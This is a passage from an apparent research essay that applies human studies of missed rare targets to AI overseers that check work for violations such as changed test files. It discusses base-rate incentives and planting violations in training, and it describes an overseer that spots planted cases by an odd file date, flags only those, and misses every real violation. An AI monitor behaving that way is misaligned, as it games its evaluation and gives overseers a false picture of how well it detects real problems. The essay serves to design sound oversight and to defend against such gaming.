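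Fleck and Mitroff's results allow another rough check of the mutual-information model. When half the pictures contained a tool and people could not correct themselves, about 9 per cent of the pictures they called "absent" did contain one. Under the model, people willing to accept that risk should stop searching once fewer than 9 per cent of pictures contain a tool. Yet when only 2 per cent did, people still found 69 per cent of the tools. This may be partly because they were told not to slip into answering "absent" automatically. It may also be because a glance at a picture reveals something with almost no effort, whereas an AI overseer learns nothing about a file's contents until it opens the file. An overseer's detection rate could therefore fall much further than a person's when violations are rare.

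### Applying the results to AI overseers

Human inspectors and AI overseers face the same incentive when violations are rare, but people give in to it partly for reasons specific to humans, such as fatigue and the habit of pressing one key. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention. Human miss rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an AI overseer would miss violations, but they show that a low base rate can increase misses even when the inspector has the skill to find the target.

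It is also easier to make a model keep investigating than to make a person do so. A forced delay does not make a person look more carefully, but software can block a verdict until the monitor has opened every changed test file. The trainer would still have to test whether the verdict depends on the contents of those files.

Planting violations in training can make them more common there, which changes what the overseer learns. Planting them after the overseer is put into use helps measure detection, but changes the overseer's behaviour only if the overseer is still learning or can tell from earlier cases how common violations are.

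Suppose a trainer adds 90 cases with planted violations to 1,000 ordinary cases, 20 of which contain real violations. About 10 per cent of all the cases now contain a violation. Suppose also that the check detects 80 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean cases. Checking each case once and flagging every positive would then be 3.6 percentage points more accurate than clearing every case. Without the planted cases, it would be less accurate than clearing every case.

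This incentive disappears if the overseer can recognise planted cases, for instance by an odd file date. It can then flag all 90 and clear everything else without opening a file. It would be right in 98.2 per cent of cases and appear to detect every planted violation, but it would miss all 20 real ones. The base rate among the remaining cases is still 2 per cent, so a single check again gains the overseer nothing.

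Trainers can reduce this risk by also planting clean cases, as Evans and colleagues did. If they edit clean and bad cases with the same tools, an odd file date no longer reveals which ones contain a violation. They can also reuse real violations from past incidents. Finally, they can compare how often the overseer finds planted violations with how often it finds real ones that people discovered independently. A much higher rate for planted violations would suggest that the overseer recognises them as planted, or that they are easier to find.
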